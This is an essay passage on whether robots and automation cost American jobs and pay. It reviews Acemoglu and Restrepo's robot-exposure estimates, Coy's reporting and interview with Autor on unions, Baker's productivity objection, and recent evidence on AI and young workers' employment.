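Longer-term data support them better. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reported that workers received 63.9 percent of the value of US output in early 2000 and 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the official series began in 1947. This share can fall even when wages rise faster than prices, as long as output per hour rises faster still. Economists disagree about how much of the fall to attribute to technology, but one would expect the share to fall if workers had lost bargaining power.

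### Autor's case for robots and unions

Coy (2022) returned to the subject in *A new book argues that unions can embrace technology that eliminates jobs*, his New York Times newsletter of January 24, 2022. He interviewed David Autor about *The Work of the Future*, which Autor had written with David Mindell, an MIT historian of engineering, and Elisabeth Reynolds, a White House adviser on manufacturing. Coy introduced Autor as someone who loves both robots and unions, whereas most people with strong views love one and hate the other.

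Autor wanted the technology and thought it was inevitable. "Most people's fear of technology is really a fear of capitalism," he told Coy, meaning that they fear what markets will do with it. Automation would raise total income, but workers might need unions to get a share and to make sure the new jobs were good. Union membership had fallen from 21 percent of private-sector workers in 1979 to 6 percent in 2019. The book calls for labor laws that make collective bargaining easier and for a higher federal minimum wage.

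By then, Autor thought, the problem was a lack of good jobs rather than a lack of jobs. Millions of people were quitting, and some economists expected employers to respond with better pay and conditions. Autor didn't think that would be enough, because the market had failed to solve the problem for four decades. He may have underestimated the market. In 2023 he, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that competition for workers after the pandemic had raised pay most for the lowest-paid workers and reversed a substantial part of the growth in wage inequality since 1980.

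One objection to relying on unions is that a union strong enough to win a share of the gains may also be strong enough to block the machine, or to insist on so many staff that the machine saves nothing. It may also bargain well for its members at the expense of people the employer then never hires. The West Coast dockworkers' 1960 agreement offers support for both sides. Their union let employers bring in labor-saving equipment in return for job guarantees and early retirement money, which is close to what Autor wants. But the guarantees covered established members and not the casual workers on the docks.

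Neither Coy nor Autor addresses this objection in the column. Autor's remark that "we can't avoid the technology" implies that unions could not hold it back for long, but a delay can still do harm, and he doesn't discuss people outside the union. Higher union wages could also encourage companies to buy "so-so" machines, an effect that Acemoglu attributed to taxes on labor.

The only other person Coy interviewed was Steve Preston, head of the charity Goodwill Industries and a former Bush administration official. Asked about unions and the minimum wage, Preston said fair wages were critical but that he focused more on helping people move into better-paid jobs. He and Autor agreed that workers need training to use automation.

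In both the 2010 story and the 2022 column, workers' pay depends on power as well as technology, and the decline of unions is part of the problem. The two pieces differ on automation. In the 2010 story, it was one of the forces that made workers disposable, and competition forced employers to adopt it. In the column, Coy gave most of his space to an economist who welcomed automation and wanted to change who benefits from it. Some of that difference is due to Autor's influence, and some is probably due to the job market, since unemployment was about 4 percent when Coy wrote the column, less than half the rate at the time of the 2010 story.

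## Do robots cost jobs? The 2017 report and its critics

In March 2017, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University released an estimate of how industrial robots had affected employment and pay in the United States. The estimate gave Coy a number to report for the jobs that machines had eliminated, something the 2010 story and the 2022 column both lack.

Earlier researchers had mostly estimated the share of jobs that machines would be able to do, and their estimates ranged from 9 to 57 percent. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) objected that employers may not buy a machine just because it exists, and that other industries may hire the people it replaces. They instead studied how employment changed between 1990 and 2007, when the number of robots in the United States and Western Europe quadrupled.

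### Inferring where the robots went

Nobody had counted robots town by town. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, surveys suppliers and reports totals by country and industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore inferred how many robots each area was likely to have from the work its people did. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which approximate local labor markets, and calculated each zone's exposure as follows:

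exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs) × (robots the industry added per thousand workers)

Suppose 10 percent of an area's workers make cars, car makers add 20 robots per thousand workers, and no other local industry adds any. The area's exposure is then two robots per thousand workers. In many parts of the country, exposure rose by less than one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In parts of Texas and the old industrial Midwest, it rose by five to ten.

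Companies may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs, so comparing exposed areas with other areas is not enough to show what robots do to employment. A car maker might automate because its union has won a large raise, or a local recession might change what employers buy. To isolate the effect of better technology, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in the same American industries. A wage dispute in Detroit should not make Swedish or Italian factories buy robots, but a better welding robot should appeal to factories in all three places. The published version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020) uses data from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. It leaves out Germany because Germany was so far ahead that its experience might have little relevance to American factories.

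They also checked whether the exposed areas had already been in decline. Between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread quickly, employment and wages there had followed much the same path as elsewhere. The results held up when they allowed for Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and the decline of routine jobs.

Two weaknesses remain. If something else hurt the same industries in Europe and America at the same time, the estimated effect of robots could include that harm too. And the car industry accounts for about two-thirds of the differences in exposure between areas, so the result could partly reflect the troubles of car towns. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by separating robots in car plants from other robots, and found effects of similar size. That is reassuring, though their estimates for the other industries are less precise.

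### Local and national losses

The table shows their estimates of what happens when an area, or the whole country, adds one robot per thousand workers.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Working paper (2017) | Published version (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Local employment-to-population ratio | −0.37 points | −0.39 points |
| Local jobs lost per robot | 6.2 | about 6 |
| Local wages | −0.73% | −0.77% |
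| National employment-to-population ratio | −0.18 to −0.34 points | −0.2 points |
| National jobs lost per robot | 3 to 5.6 | 3.3 |
| National wages | −0.25% to −0.5% | −0.42% |

Suppose an area with 200,000 workers gains one robot per thousand workers, or 200 robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures work out to about 0.6 workers per resident, so the area has about 333,000 people. A fall of 0.39 percentage points in the employment-to-population ratio is then about 1,300 jobs, or 1,200 using their rounded figure of six jobs per robot. This loss is relative to a similar area that gained no robots, so total employment could still rise if the area was growing for other reasons.

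Most of these 1,300 people would not have worked beside a robot, because manufacturing accounts for only about a third of the local decline in the published version. The rest is in businesses such as construction, shops and personal services, which have fewer customers when factory workers lose their pay.

The national loss is smaller because other places benefit. Robots make cars cheaper for buyers everywhere, and the people who own the robots may live far from the factory. Both groups have more to spend, which creates jobs elsewhere. At the published rate of 3.3 jobs per robot, the country would lose 660 jobs to the 200 robots, about half the local loss. *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary from NBER, which issued the working paper, mistakenly gives the upper national figure of 5.6 jobs per robot as the loss in a local labor market.

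The local estimates come fairly directly from the data, but the national ones also depend on a model of how areas trade with each other. The working paper's upper figure includes every kind of job lost in exposed areas. The lower one includes only jobs in industries that use many robots, on the assumption that losses in local shops and services do not add up to a national loss. For the published version, Acemoglu and Restrepo added local services and the sharing of profits across the country to the model and got a single figure near the bottom of the earlier range.

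Both versions assume that a robot cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by about 30 percent. On that assumption, the working paper estimated a national loss of 5.6 jobs per robot. A saving of 50 percent lowered the estimate to 4.65, while a saving of only 10 percent raised it to about the size of the local loss. Robots that save little therefore reduce employment the most, as with Acemoglu's "so-so" technologies.

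The effect on employment also seems to fade. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their study period to 2014, the local loss fell to about four jobs per robot, but the effect on wages was 40 percent larger. They suggest some of the lost employment may have come back as wages adjusted. If so, a study that counts only jobs will understate how much robots hurt workers over time.

### "More Robots, Fewer Jobs"

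Rojanasakul and Coy published their article in May 2017, two months after the working paper. They reported the paper's central finding that robots had reduced employment and pay in the places most exposed to them. They also cited figures showing that American employers had increased their robot purchases. According to CEPR (2017), which repeated these figures, employers had installed an average of 22,000 robots a year over the previous three years, compared with a pre-recession peak of around 16,000.

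The journalists added official data on industries' equipment and output, but warned that these data could not show cause. The warning was necessary because if a furniture company closes its least mechanized factory in response to cheap imports and keeps its most modern one, it will have fewer workers and more equipment per worker. This looks like automation, even though the company has bought no machines. The article's case that robots reduce employment therefore depends on Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose method was meant to deal with this problem.

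The official data are more useful for showing where automation cannot be the main explanation for job losses. Textile and paper companies automated little but still lost many jobs. If robots were the main reason factory work declined, employment should have fallen least in the industries that bought the fewest robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures show the same contrast. Makers of cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products adopted the most robots. Between 1992 and 2007, the value they added to their materials grew by 2 to 4 percent a year while they used less labor. In textiles, paper and printing, value added fell along with employment, a decline Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute mostly to offshoring, Chinese imports and the rise of digital media.

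Counting robots alone would not show whether automation eliminated textile jobs, because the federation's definition of a robot excludes single-purpose machines. An automatic loom does not count, even if it replaces many weavers. The journalists were right to look beyond robots, because data on all kinds of equipment are a better check.

They concluded that "robots are only part of the problem", and the estimates support them. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the national loss from robots at between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs. American manufacturers cut nearly 4 million jobs between 1990 and 2007, so robots would explain less than a fifth of that loss even if every job lost to robots had been in a factory. Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculated that Chinese imports had reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots had.

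A reader who saw only the headline, "More Robots, Fewer Jobs", might think robots explained the weak job market of 2017, but the article does not support that view.

### Baker's productivity objection

Dean Baker attacked that view in a CEPR post on May 10, 2017, citing the article as an example of it. If robots were replacing people, he argued, output per hour of human work should soar. Instead, productivity growth had averaged less than 1 percent a year over the previous decade, compared with 3 percent from 1995 to 2005 and from 1947 to 1973. In manufacturing, where most of the robots were, it had averaged less than 0.2 percent a year over the previous four years, even as companies installed more of them. He concluded that robots could explain little of the weakness in wages and hiring during the recovery. The Economic Policy Institute agreed that productivity growth was too low, not too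 high.

Baker's logic is sound within limits, but his slow decade began roughly when Acemoglu and Restrepo's main period, 1990 to 2007, ended. That period includes all the years from 1995 to 2005 that Baker praised for fast growth. Slow productivity growth after 2007 cannot show that robots spared jobs before then.

There were also too few robots to have much effect on national productivity growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people in the tasks it takes over. On that basis, 22,000 new robots a year do the work of 66,000 people, less than 0.05 percent of all American workers. That is too small to detect in a national growth rate of 1 percent, or even 3 percent. In the working paper, adding one robot per thousand workers raises gross domestic product by only 0.13 percent in total, and the country took about 14 years to add that many. The area with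 200,000 workers could lose its 1,300 jobs without any visible change in national productivity.

Baker's manufacturing figure is harder to answer. The 66,000 is about 0.5 percent of the roughly 12.4 million factory workers in 2017. If nearly all the new robots went to factories and none replaced an old robot, they should have raised manufacturing productivity by around half a percentage point a year. Actual growth was less than half of that, so something else must have been holding productivity down. Such slow growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that robots were transforming factory work, though they may still have had some effect.

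Another possible reply is that some automation is only "so-so", meaning that it saves very little money. This reply is weaker against Baker than it may seem. A checkout kiosk that costs as much as the cashier it replaces saves the store nothing, but the store still sells the same goods with fewer hours of work, so its output per hour rises. National productivity can stay flat only if something else offsets that gain, such as the cashier moving to a less productive job. This is possible, and Autor had described people crowding into low-paid service work.

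Economists also disagree about how much robots add to productivity. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual productivity growth, far more than Acemoglu and Restrepo's model implies. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declined. If they are right, the effect of robots should be easier to see in the productivity data, which makes Baker's objection stronger.

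The objection therefore applies to the headline if readers take it to explain the weak national job market after the recession. It does not refute the local job losses that Rojanasakul and Coy cited from the study. It also does not contradict their conclusion, since Baker also thought that most of the problem had other causes.

### Robots, productivity and AI since 2017

Later research helps explain why looking only at companies with robots can give a misleading picture of how robots affect jobs. Acemoglu also worked on a study of French manufacturers, and as Peter Dizikes reported, firms that adopted robots quickly tended to add workers. Job losses were concentrated in firms that adopted them more slowly, probably because the early adopters took business from their rivals. The robot-equipped warehouse that Grobart described in Businessweek could therefore have been good for its own staff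 while people elsewhere lost work.

Robots have not spread through American workplaces as fast as some expected. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their estimates to a 2015 scenario from the Boston Consulting Group, in which the world's stock of robots would quadruple by 2025. The scenario implied 5.25 more robots per thousand American workers and an employment-to-population ratio 1 percentage point lower. American employers installed roughly 30,000 to 40,000 robots a year for most of that decade, by the federation's count. Even if they had retired no old ones, they would have added fewer than three robots per thousand workers. At the rate Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated, that would lower the ratio by around half a point or less.

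Productivity growth has since recovered from the rate that troubled Baker. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average growth over the current business cycle at 2.2 percent a year, up from an earlier estimate of 2.0 percent, partly because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it first thought, while its estimate of output had not changed. Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

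By Baker's test, automation could be replacing more work now than in 2017, but robots are probably not the reason. If industrial robots were responsible, productivity should be growing fastest in manufacturing. In the third quarter of 2026, it grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, compared with 3.6 percent in the nonfarm business sector as a whole, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a good deal, however, and these do not show what caused the growth.

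Artificial intelligence is another candidate. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford University, published a study with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. This is stronger evidence than the chart of productivity and employment that Brynjolfsson relied on in 2013, because it compares people within the same firms. But technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which may account for some of the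 decline among young programmers. The relative fall of 13 percent also does not show how many jobs the country lost, because some of those young people may have found other work, just as the local losses from robots overstate the national ones.
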